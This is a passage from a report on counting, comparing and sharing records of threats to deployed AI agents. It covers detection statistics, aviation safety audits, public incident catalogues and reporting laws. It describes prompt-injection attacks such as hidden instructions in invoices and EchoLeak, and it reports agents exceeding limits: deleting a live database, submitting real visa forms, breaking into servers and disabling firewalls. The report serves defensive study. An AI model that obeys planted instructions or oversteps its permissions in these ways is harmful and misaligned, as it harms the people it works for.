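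Gupta's results show that an agent can reach the correct final state and still fail the task. Of 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 ended with the right files and issues but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final report, and in 311 the agent had also skipped documents it was supposed to read.

### A worked example

Suppose a site records 500 threats in a year:

| Outcome | Threats |
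|---|---|
| Incapable | 60 |
| Filtered | 200 |
| Handled | 70 |
| No effect | 120 |
| Error, stopped by a permission check | 40 |
| Error, consequence | 10 |

The agent mismanaged 50 threats, or 10% of the total. The permission check stopped 40 of these errors, and the other 10, or 2% of all threats, had consequences.

The 10% figure understates the agent's error rate, because 260 of the threats either never reached it or could not have worked. The agent mismanaged 50 of the remaining 240, or about 21%. If the site removed its filter and the 200 filtered threats turned out to be as dangerous as those 240, the agent would make about 42 more errors. If the permission check still stopped four in five errors, there would be about 8 more consequences, nearly doubling the total.

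The two percentages can also move in opposite directions. If the site meets 500 threats again the next year and a better model makes only 25 errors, the mismanaged share falls to 5%. But if someone has loosened the permission check and it stops only 10 of those errors, the other 15 threats have consequences, and that share rises to 3%. A site that tracked only errors would miss the rise in consequences, which is the more serious change.

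### Spreading a fix to other sites

Once one site has worked out what happened, others can often protect themselves before they meet the same threat:

| Measure | What the other sites need to know | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool version | The tool's name and the affected versions | Work that depends on the tool stops |
| Block a source | The web address, the sender or the text's fingerprint | An attacker can move or reword the text |
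| Replace credentials | Which passwords and keys the threat could have exposed, and since when | Data already taken stays taken |
| Add a regression test | The content, the task and the correct outcome | It covers only threats that somebody has found |

After one site found the leak in the email tool postmark-mcp, others could have searched their logs for the affected version, disabled it, and replaced any passwords in the emails it had sent. A site that had not recorded tool versions would have had to treat all its past emails as exposed.

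Google has published its process for Workspace, the set of office products that includes Gmail and Docs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how the company turns one discovered attack into protection across these products:

1. Google learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers whom it rewards, and public reports.
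2. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, classify its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.
3. Software generates variants of the attack. Google uses some to train its defences and holds others back for testing.
4. For an urgent threat, staff change a setting in a central policy engine, for example to block a text pattern. Retraining the detectors takes longer, and Google also trains Gemini itself to disregard planted instructions.
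5. Google simulates attacks on its products with and without the new defence, to measure the difference.

The quick change in step 4 gives some protection while the slower work continues, and the variants in step 3 reduce the risk that a defence recognises only the original wording. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the process works. Google also controls every product involved, whereas separate companies have to pass the record on and each make the change themselves.

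A regression test recreates the conditions of an old failure after every change to the system, to check that the failure hasn't returned. For the supplier-payment agent, an engineer could take the stored invoice, replace the real account numbers with invented ones, and run the task in a test environment. The agent passes if it does not pay the account in the hidden text. A second invoice, with a genuine, confirmed change of bank details, would show whether a fix has made the agent refuse legitimate work. Xiao and colleagues paired unsafe and safe tasks in the same way, such as microwaving a fork and microwaving a potato.

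Each site should run the test on its own agent, because an agent with a different model or system prompt may respond differently. One run is rarely enough. If an agent obeys a planted text 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 30 independent runs have about a 4% chance.

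## Comparing threat rates between deployment sites

A fair comparison of threat counts between deployment sites adjusts for how often the agents ran, how well each site detects threats, and what type of work the agents did. Suppose one company's agents recorded 400 external threats in three months and another's recorded 150. The first company may have run its agents more often, had a better detector, or sent its agents to the open web while the second kept them on internal files. Adjusting for any of these differences can change which site looks worse.

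### Choosing the denominator

The right measure of exposure depends on the question:

| Question | Divide by | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a task meet a threat? | Runs | Treating a two-minute run and a two-hour run as equal exposure |
| How reliable is a tool? | Tool calls | Counting every retry as a new call |
| How much of what the agents read is hostile or damaged? | Documents or pages read | Leaving out documents that a filter removed |

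A site with more threats per run than another can have fewer threats per page. Suppose one site's research agents read 40 pages per run and meet 8 planted instructions in 1,000 runs, while another site's agents read 5 pages per run and meet 2 in 1,000 runs. The first site has four times as many threats per run, but it has 0.2 threats per 1,000 pages and the second has 0.4, so the second site's sources are worse. The rate per run helps predict how many tasks will need attention, and the rate per page is more useful for deciding which sources to trust.

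Retries mostly distort rates per call. If a tool fails on 10 of 1,000 requests and the software retries each failure five times without success, the log contains 1,050 calls, of which 60 failed. The failure rate is then 5.7%, compared with 1% if each request and its retries count once. The same tool would therefore seem much less reliable at one site than at another if their retry settings differed in this way.

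The denominator should also leave out operations in which the threat could not have appeared. If half of a site's runs never open a web page, including them halves its rate of web-based injections.

### A comparison in three steps

The figures below are invented. For simplicity, each run has at most one threat and one flag.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged threats | 400 | 150 |
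| **Flags per 1,000 runs** | **2.0** | **3.0** |
| Precision | 80% | 60% |
| Real threats among the flags | 320 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% |
| Estimated real threats | 640 | 100 |
| **Corrected rate per 1,000 runs** | **3.2** | **2.0** |

Dividing by runs is the first step. Site A has more flags, but B has the higher rate. The second step corrects for detection:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{flags} \times \text{precision}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{exposure}}$$

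The correction multiplies A's rate by 1.6 and B's by about 0.67, so A now has the higher rate. A's detector misses half of the real threats, so the true number is well above the number of flags. B's detector misses few, but two in five of its flags are false alarms.

The third step separates the types of work. Some runs browse the web and others use only internal systems:

| | A: runs | A: threats | A: per 1,000 | B: runs | B: threats | B: per 1,000 |
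|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 160,000 | 608 | 3.8 | 10,000 | 60 | 6.0 |
| Internal | 40,000 | 32 | 0.8 | 40,000 | 40 | 1.0 |
| All | 200,000 | 640 | 3.2 | 50,000 | 100 | 2.0 |

B has the higher rate for both types of work. A's overall rate is higher only because browsing is riskier and makes up 80% of A's runs, compared with 20% of B's. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Standardisation removes it by applying each site's rates to the same mix of tasks. With equal shares of browsing and internal runs, the rates are

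$$A: 0.5 \times 3.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 2.3 \qquad B: 0.5 \times 6.0 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 3.5$$

and the order reverses again.

A manager at site A who needs to know how many threats its agents will meet should use the corrected rate, 3.2, because those agents mostly browse. The standardised rates are for comparing how many threats the same work would meet at each site.

B has the higher rate in both rows, so it would rank above A under any shared task mix. When neither site is higher in both rows, the ranking can depend on the mix. Suppose a third site has a rate of 2.8 for browsing and 1.6 for internal work. Its combined rate is lower than A's if browsing makes up 80% of the mix (2.6 against 3.2), but higher if browsing makes up 20% (1.8 against 1.4). Analysts should therefore choose the mix before they see the results, and publish the rate for each task as well.

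Several things could still undermine the conclusion that B is worse:

- The internal rates depend on only 16 confirmed flags at A and 36 at B, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 could easily be chance.
- If 40 of B's 60 browsing threats came from one poisoned page, its rate without that page would be 2.0, well below A's. An analyst can check this with the cause identifiers in the threat records.
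- Browsing may mean different things at the two sites. If B's browsing runs read 40 pages each and A's read 20, B has 0.15 threats per 1,000 pages and A has 0.19.
- The split assumes that each detector works equally well on both types of work. A site with enough data should estimate precision and sensitivity separately for each.

### Estimating sensitivity

Precision is fairly easy to measure because reviewers can check the flags, and A has only 400. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed threats are among the runs that nobody flagged. A site can search those runs directly, or plant threats of its own and see how many get flagged.

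The direct method is to review a random sample of unflagged runs. In the example, A has 320 missed threats in 199,600 unflagged runs, or 1.6 per 1,000. A sample of 1,000 runs would contain one or two missed threats on average, and about one in five such samples would contain none. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 16. If reviewers found exactly 16, the 95% confidence interval for A's sensitivity would still extend from about 38% to 64%. Reviewing 10,000 runs at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

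A site can get more from the same effort by sampling heavily where misses are likely, such as runs that scored just below the detector's threshold. It then has to weight the results by the share of each group that it reviewed. If it just adds up the misses, it will overstate how many there are.

An audit overestimates a site's sensitivity when the reviewers also miss threats. If they recognise only 8 of the 16 missed threats, the site will estimate its sensitivity at 67% instead of 50%, and its corrected rate will be 2.4 per 1,000 instead of 3.2. Silent failures are especially easy to overlook. Adding a few known cases to the reviewers' sample gives a rough idea of how many threats they overlook.

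The other method is to plant harmless test threats. For example, hidden text in a test invoice might ask the agent to add a meaningless code word to its summary, or a copy of a supplier file in a test account might lack its last 20 rows. The site then counts how many of these the detector flags. Planted tests take much less work than audits, because every one contains a threat. If the detector's true sensitivity is 50%, an estimate from 200 tests will usually be within 7 percentage points of it.

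A precise estimate can still be wrong, because the tests measure sensitivity only to threats that resemble them. Suppose site A's detector catches 90% of planted instructions and 10% of forged data, and its agents meet equal numbers of both. Its real sensitivity is 50%. If all the tests are planted instructions, the site will measure 90% and calculate a corrected rate of 1.8 per 1,000, just over half the true rate. Tests copied from published attacks can also overstate sensitivity, since the detector's maker may have trained it on the same texts. Other tests can understate it. A request for a code word looks less suspicious than a request for a password, so a detector may miss the test but catch a real attempt to steal a password.

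Sites that compare threat rates should use the same planted tests and replace them regularly. They should also run at least a small random audit, because only an audit can find types of threat that nobody thought to plant.

### When an audit finds no threats

Finding no threats in a sample doesn't show that there are none. If a share $p$ of runs contain a missed threat, the chance that $n$ random runs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the rule of three:

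$$p_{\text{max}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 95% confidence, the true share is no higher than about 3 divided by the sample size.

Suppose B reviews 1,000 unflagged runs and finds no threats. With 10 missed threats across all its unflagged runs, this would happen about 82% of the time. The rule gives an upper limit of 3 missed threats per 1,000 unflagged runs, or about 150 in total. B confirmed 90 threats among its flagged runs, so its true total could be anywhere from 90 to 240, its sensitivity as low as 38%, and its rate from 1.8 to 4.8 per 1,000 runs. A's corrected rate of 3.2 is inside that range, so B can't tell from this audit which site has more threats per run. To lower the limit to 0.2 per 1,000, B would have to review 15,000 unflagged runs and find no threats.

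The rule holds only if the sample is random, the runs are independent and reviewers would have recognised a threat. If missed threats cluster, as when one bad page affects many runs on the same afternoon, the true limit is higher.

### How aviation observers collect comparable data

Airlines faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. They have pilots' own reports and automatic flight monitoring, which flags only flights that exceed set limits. *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that both sources depend on something having gone wrong. A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), the kind of audit behind the aviation archive, instead covers a sample of ordinary flights.

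The sample leaves out training flights and pilot tests, where crews follow procedures closely. The FAA recommends matching each fleet's share of the observations to its share of departures, with at least 50 flights per fleet. It also advises waiting at least a year after a major accident before observing crews, because they will be unusually sensitive to being watched. ICAO treats results from fewer than 25 crews as case studies. Fifty flights are enough only for common events. If 8 of 50 flights have a certain problem, the true share could be from about 8% to 29%. If none do, the true share could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three.

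For agents, the equivalent is a random sample of ordinary runs from each type of task. It should leave out tests, and probably also the weeks after a well-publicised attack.

*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by Klinect, Murray and colleagues, describes the safeguards that keep flight crews from being penalized for what an observer sees. Observers don't record names, flight numbers or dates, and the airline and the pilots' association sign an agreement that rules out discipline. Any crew may refuse an observer without giving a reason, but many refusals are a sign of distrust and a reason to suspend the audit. Without these protections, according to Merritt and Klinect, crews would put on their best "angel performance" and the airline would learn nothing new. The engineers who choose an AI agent's tools also have jobs to lose, and they often decide what the site logs.

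All the observers at an airline use one form, with fixed codes for threats and errors and room for a written account of the flight. Most are the airline's own pilots. They train for about five days, including practice flights and a session to correct differences in how they code. Klinect and colleagues try to limit each observer to 15 flights, since writing up one flight can take three or four hours. The FAA suggests drawing 10% to 20% of the team from pilots with audit experience at other airlines, who can spot threats that the airline's own staff no longer notice. Sites with AI agents could similarly have outside reviewers read a tenth of each site's sample. Having reviewers at every site code one shared set of traces would also help, because any differences in those results must come from the reviewers.

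After the flights, analysts read each written account and check the codes against it. Airline representatives then compare the entries with the company's manuals. They delete an error if the observer recorded it because a pilot skipped a spoken call that the airline doesn't require. ICAO warns that preparing the data typically takes longer than collecting it.

An airline can use data of this kind to compare itself with others on more than one measure. In a presentation by Klinect, one airline had aircraft threats on 52% of its flights, compared with an average of 32% in the archive of past audits. Its crews mismanaged 9% of those threats, compared with an average of 15%. A single score could have hidden that this airline faced aircraft threats more often than average and that its crews seem to have managed them better.

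The mismanaged share depends on how many trivial threats observers record. If crews mismanage 20 threats, the share is 20% when observers record 100 threats and 5% when they record 400. Airlines' shares are comparable only if their observers apply the same threshold for what counts as a threat, which is much of the reason observers are trained.

### From two threats per flight to 4.2

Even in this programme, the recorded threat rate more than doubled, but flying probably didn't become twice as hazardous. *On error management*, an early article from the University of Texas project, gave an average of two threats per flight, and the archive for 2002 to 2006 gives 4.2.

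The earlier figure is based on much less evidence than it seems to be. The article mentions more than 3,500 observed flights, but only the three most recent of the project's eight audits had covered threats, according to *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999). *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* (Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues) describes what appear to be the same three audits, from July 1997 to November 1998. They covered 123 flights at a commuter airline and about 100 at each of two long-haul airlines, with an average of 1.91 threats per flight.

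Several things changed between the two figures:

- *The airlines.* The three early audits found 3.3, 2.5 and 0.4 threats per flight. The low figure probably belongs to the commuter airline, since that fits the overall average best. Without it, the average would have been about 2.9, which closes more than 40% of the gap. The later archive covers 25 audits.
- *The form.* The early observers noted threats on an addendum to a checklist about crew behaviour. Later observers had a worksheet for listing each threat and how the crew handled it, which probably led them to record more.
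- *The checks.* By 2006 the programme required observer training, recalibration and two rounds of data checking, which may also have changed the count.
- *The flying.* Crews may really have met more threats.

None of these sources separates the four effects, so the size of any real increase is unknown. The early researchers warned that airlines differed too much for the data to represent the industry. Better checking makes data from different airlines more comparable, but an average still depends on which airlines it includes.

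A trend in threat rates is most reliable when the sites, tasks and method stay the same. If a site has to replace its detector or reporting form, it should use the old and new versions side by side for a while. If the new version finds 1.4 times as many threats in the same 5,000 runs, the site can multiply its old figures by 1.4 to compare them with the new ones.

Rates measured with the same method can still differ by chance. In the FAA's example of a successful repeat audit, an airline's share of unstable landing approaches falls from 16% to 12% in three years. If each audit covered 300 flights, the number of unstable approaches would fall from 48 to 36. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the underlying rate had not changed.

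### Sites that look less

A site that puts less effort into finding threats will report fewer of them. If site A installed a detector with 90% sensitivity and the same precision, its uncorrected rate would rise from 2.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 runs. If customers or managers judge the site by that rate, it will look better if it keeps the old detector, and best if it switches the detector off and reports no threats.

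Correcting for sensitivity removes this incentive only if the sensitivity estimate is accurate. A site that plants test threats that are easy to detect will overstate its sensitivity and so understate its threats. A site can also lower its rate by adding runs that meet no threats. If site A scheduled another 200,000 trivial internal runs of this kind, its corrected rate would fall from 3.2 to 1.6. Standardising by task would remove much of that effect, but not all, because the rate for internal runs would fall too.

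The safest arrangement is for someone outside the site to draw the audit sample and plant the tests. Where that isn't possible, each published rate should come with the number of unflagged runs reviewed, the number and type of planted tests, and the share of records with an unknown outcome. An unaudited site should appear in the comparison as "unknown", not zero. Managers can also reward results that a site can't improve by ignoring threats, such as finding a higher share of tests planted by an outsider.

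Aviation also reduces the incentive by hiding the airlines' names. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005), Don Gunther of Continental Airlines explains that an airline can compare its results with those of other airlines without knowing which airlines they are. If only that airline has a problem, it can look for what it is doing wrong, and if they all have it, the industry can work on it together. An airline gains little by looking good in such a comparison. But a customer choosing between two suppliers of AI agents needs the names, which gives the suppliers a strong incentive to look less hard for threats. For that customer, the only trustworthy comparison is probably an audit by an outsider who uses the same method at both suppliers.

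## Sharing records and reading public catalogues

A company that runs one or two AI agents will meet many threats that other companies have already dealt with. It can learn about them from public catalogues of incidents or from records that other organisations agree to share. Catalogues contain only cases that somebody chose to publish, which leaves out nearly all the threats that agents handled well. Shared records could include those, but few organisations exchange them yet.

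### How the Agent Incident Registry selects its cases

The Agent Incident Registry is the public catalogue closest in design to the threat records described here. On 5 September 2026, it had 487 records of events that became public from 2022 onwards, according to Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, lists of software vulnerabilities, researchers' write-ups, court filings and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they compared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging the duplicates removed 115 candidates.

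A case enters the registry only if the team can quote a sentence that establishes the event from at least one source it has retrieved. Another 52 leads failed this test and don't count in any of the statistics. For 30 of the 487 records, the source is a secondary report. The rule ensures that somebody made the claim but, as Kumar and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that every detail is true.

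The registry counts events, not victims or runs:

- Several reports of one event produce one record.
- A campaign produces one record, however many malicious packages or victims it involved.
- A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm.

An outage that disrupts 200 runs would therefore produce 200 threat records at a deployment site and at most one in the registry.

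Each record also has a field for realized harm, which is true only if a real party suffered a consequence. A Replit agent's deletion of a live database meets that definition because a customer lost data. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, counts as a demonstrated capability because no source documented harm to a customer. This report's earlier threat record for EchoLeak has "unknown" in that field, which seems safer because a yes-or-no field can't show whether anybody looked for harm.

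### Why 24% is not a risk estimate

Kumar and colleagues base their main finding on a core group of 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. This leaves out cases where the AI system was only the target, or where a person acted on its output. Realized harm occurred in 81 of the 336, or 24%. Their detailed counts show how strongly that share depends on how the cases became public:

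| How the case became public | Core records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| Failure with no adversary | 38 | 34 | 89% |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the public | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 336 | 81 | 24% |

Almost all the cases in the last two groups are weaknesses that somebody found before they hurt anyone. If researchers had published twice as many of them, with the same outcomes, the overall share would have fallen to about 15% without any agent becoming safer.

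A few prolific publishers also strongly affect the share of records with realized harm. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources. The ordinary 95% confidence interval is 20% to 29%, but grouping records by source widens it to 15% to 38%. Both intervals describe only this collection of public cases.

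The registry can't show that greater autonomy makes realized harm more likely, although the raw figures suggest it. Realized harm occurred in 8% of the core records about assistants, which act within a conversation with a user, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, the rates of realized harm are similar, at 6 out of 7 for assistants and 30 out of 33 for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues also standardised the full catalogue, giving each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure types. The share of records with realized harm was then 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Some of these groups are tiny, so autonomy may still matter.

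### Failures without an attacker

The full catalogue contains 92 failures that no adversary triggered, and 87 of them caused harm. They include agents that ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to publish. Only 38 of the 92 are in the core group, and most of the others involve physical machines such as driverless vehicles.

Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey planted instructions. The benchmark combines 17 user tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. In every case the attack arrives in a tool's response, so none tests a failure that occurs without an attacker. The researchers matched the cases to only three of the registry's 12 types of system: enterprise assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186).

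This is a fair warning to a team that relies on a single benchmark, although InjecAgent was designed to test only injections. Covering three of the 12 types also doesn't mean covering a quarter of the risk, because the registry can't show how common or serious each type is in use.

The 92 failures can include agents that went wrong with no outside cause, so they are not a count of accidental external threats either. The registry's eight families of trigger include planted instructions, malicious components and the physical environment, but none is specific to tool failures or malformed data. To find those cases, a reader has to search the original trigger descriptions, which are kept in the registry.

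A case that became public in October shows why the distinction matters. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. A threat record would list the failed page load as the external threat and the submission of the real form as the agent error. The label "no adversary" would be correct, but it would omit the failed page load, which an engineer could reproduce in a test.

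### What the registry leaves out, and who owns it

In 390 of the 487 records, the source has no information about safeguards, so the registry can't show which safeguards work. The field for the access the agent's tools had is "unknown" in every record.

One curator assigned or settled the labels. A second person then checked every record, but could see the existing labels. This probably caught slips, but it doesn't measure whether two people working separately would agree, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistics. They marked 113 records as debatable on who acted. Among the 380 records in which an agent of any kind acted, 33% involved realized harm, though that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable records are resolved.

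The researchers work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* reports that Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, the security company behind the registry. Help Net Security's *Anaconda combines agent swarms with autonomous security testing* (2026) reports that Anaconda now includes the registry in its commercial platform and promotes it as an independent way to check vendors' claims. A catalogue owned by one vendor is not independent in the usual sense. Nothing suggests that the company's interest changed any label, but in September a correction process outside its control was still only planned.

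The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), recommends the data to researchers who want to measure trends, but Kumar and colleagues warn in their paper that changes over time reflect what people disclosed. The operator of the supplier-payment agent could more sensibly use the registry to look up attacks on similar agents, turn a few into tests, and check whether its existing tests leave out a type of system or trigger. The operator should ask permission before copying the data, because the website reserves all rights until an open licence appears.

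### Other public catalogues

Manifold Security, another security company, keeps a ledger of agents that took harmful actions their operators did not intend, which excludes cases where operators used agents to cause harm on purpose. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger listed 59 incidents on 30 October 2026, all from July 2025 to September 2026. Like Anaconda, Manifold has a commercial reason to draw attention to dangerous agents.

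The median time from the first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. That figure includes any time before the company noticed the problem, so it reflects delays in detection as well as in reporting. It is probably too low as an estimate for all such incidents, because the ledger omits incidents that nobody has disclosed and includes recent ones only if they were disclosed quickly.

Manifold's findings on missing details are more useful to someone designing a record. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. A site usually can't tell from a public account whether its own agent has the same weakness. Ezell and colleagues saw the same problem in incident reporting generally, where public data leave out sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning and browser history.

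The older databases cover AI systems of every kind. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2026, or about four reports per incident. It found that the database's basic fields, such as the date and the parties harmed, are nearly always complete, but the optional fields on causes and types of failure are mostly empty. The number of reports per incident mainly reflects publicity. The database has 12 reports on the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but only one on an OpenAI agent's reported break-in to an internal chip-design server.

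AI writes the summaries in the OECD's monitor of incidents and hazards, and some entries describe no event. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) is about a start-up that had raised $6 million, and according to its summary, no incident had occurred. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026) covers a research finding that desktop agents often delete databases or disable firewalls, but the explanation beneath it describes this as harm the agents directly caused. Under the registry's rules, the finding would probably count as a demonstration. Anyone who counts threats from the monitor should read each entry first.

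| Catalogue | Size | What counts as a case | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records, September 2026 | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability involving an agent | 285 records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations |
| Manifold's ledger | 59 incidents, October 2026 | A harmful action that the agent's operator did not intend | Few details about causes |
| AI Incident Database | 1,366 incidents, March 2026 | Alleged harm or near harm involving any AI system | Fields on causes are mostly empty |
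| OECD monitor | Grows with the news | An incident or hazard in news reports | Some entries describe no event |
| METR's catalogue | 44 incidents, 2026 | An agent that deliberately acted against its user's intention | Leaves out agents that a threat merely misled |

The last row is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The catalogue scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it hid. If an agent paid a thief because it believed a forged invoice, the case would not belong there.

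Adding these totals would count some events several times, since the registry drew on other incident databases for its candidates. The best-known recent cases also provide little evidence about ordinary work. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents had exceeded their limits during cybersecurity tests. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* points out that none of these events happened in normal commercial use.

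### What sites can exchange

Sites can share three kinds of information, which differ in how much they reveal and how quickly they are useful:

| What a site shares | Example from the supplier-payment agent | Who can use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of hostile content | The fingerprint of the hidden text, and the address of the page or sender | Any site that reads similar content | A wrong indicator blocks legitimate content |
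| Tool fault notice | Version 2.3 of the balance tool returned old figures from 4 to 6 May without an error | Sites with the same tool | The tool's maker may dispute it |
| Full threat record | All the fields, including the agent's response and the outcome | Researchers and sites with similar agents | It can expose customers and weak defences |

Security teams already exchange indicators of ordinary attacks, such as the addresses of servers that send malicious software. An exact fingerprint misses reworded text, so Krawczyk and colleagues review ways to measure how similar a new item is to a known one. A looser match catches more rewordings but also more harmless text. The receiving site should therefore test a new indicator on a few weeks of its own harmless documents before using it to block anything.

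Tool fault notices have no equally established channel. A notice should give the tool and its version, what the agents received, when the fault began and ended, and a test call that other sites can run to check for the same fault. The dates matter most for a silent failure, because other sites have to find the decisions their agents based on wrong data. The operator in the example would recheck every payment from 4 to 6 May.

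Of the three, only full records can show how well agents cope. To support a rate, the site must also send the exposure and the threats that came to nothing. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. The institute had disabled some safeguards, so this 8% rate doesn't apply to products on sale, but another laboratory could repeat the test and compare its result.

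In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to collect such material. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would look for recurring failures. It could then publish detection rules, tests and policies that software can apply directly. The draft rules were published for public comment, so the details may change.

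### Identifiers and formats

Two sites can combine their records only if they can tell when they mean the same thing. Three kinds of identifier are useful, and they answer different questions:

- A CVE number, like the one in the EchoLeak record, identifies a vulnerability in a product.
- A catalogue number identifies a published event. EchoLeak's in the Agent Incident Registry is AIR-2025-0039.
- A site's own record number identifies one encounter in one run.

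If 30 sites each encountered the EchoLeak attack, they would create at least 30 record numbers, but all the records could cite the same CVE number as their cause. The CVE registry never reuses a number, and when it merges two records, the old number redirects to the surviving record. A site's own numbers should work the same way, or a correction will break other people's references.

CVE numbers are for security vulnerabilities, so a tool fault such as returning last week's balance will not usually have one. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes contributions about weaknesses in AI systems, but it helps little with such faults. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website, and they note that it doesn't currently cover systems in operation. The best shared label for an ordinary tool fault is probably the tool's name and version plus the date the fault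 began.

For hostile content, sites can use STIX, a common format for threat intelligence. A STIX indicator has a pattern to search for and can have an expiry date. A separate object, called a sighting, records that the indicator has been seen and how many times. An exchange can therefore record that 12 sites met the same planted text without copying the text 12 times. STIX has no specific object for stale data or timeouts, so sites that want to share records of these failures as well as hostile content need either a STIX extension or a plain table with agreed columns. The registry offers its data in JSON and CSV, which almost any software can read.

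Sites that share records also need some agreement on what to write in free text. The Eurasia Review article suggests that a near-miss report should state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the event and its effects. The threat record described earlier has a place for most of these, but not for the assignment. A site that shares records should add it, because an outsider can't judge an agent's action without knowing what the user asked for.

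### Removing private data and working attacks

Replacing each account number with a consistent label preserves the evidence within one site, but if two sites label the same thief's account "account 2" and "account 7", nobody can see the connection. Both sites could instead compute a fingerprint of the number with the same public formula, which would produce matching labels but hide the number poorly. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so an ordinary computer can fingerprint all of them within minutes and look up the match. Mixing a secret key into the formula stops outsiders from doing this, but any member with the key still can.

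The site should usually share only the thief's account number in full, and only with a restricted group. The recipients need that number to block payments to the account, but they have no use for the supplier's or the customer's. The site should also round amounts and dates, because a record of a payment of $48,317 by a shipping company on 3 June may identify the company to anyone in the trade, even with its name removed.

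Attackers can also learn from shared records, because the exact planted text that helps other sites build tests is just as useful for copying the attack. The Agent Incident Registry publishes only short excerpts and no new attack texts, although Kumar and colleagues accept that its links could make existing ones easier to find. A site could reasonably publish the fingerprint and a description of the method, send the exact text to the affected vendor immediately, and share it with other vetted sites after the vendor has released a fix. This delays protection for sites that could have used the text sooner, and withholding it does little good if attackers are already using it widely.

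An exchange can itself be an entry channel for threats. If a recipient's agent reads incoming records, a dishonest member could plant instructions in the description field. A member could also falsely report a competitor's web address as hostile and have it blocked at hundreds of sites. Software should treat shared records as outside content, and the exchange should record who submitted each one, even if it withholds the name from other members.

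### Reporting duties in the EU and US states

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state. As enacted in 2025, it sets a high threshold for these incidents, which generally must involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developers in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. New York enacted its own law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

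The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a wider definition. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The duty to report falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models. The duty starts on different dates for different systems, so providers have to check which rules already apply to them.

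SAFE's draft rules would bind only its members, but they are closer to what agents do. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses.

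The table applies these definitions to four invented records and one real case, assuming that the law covers the company and the system. A regulator could read some of the definitions differently.

| Record | California | EU AI Act | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
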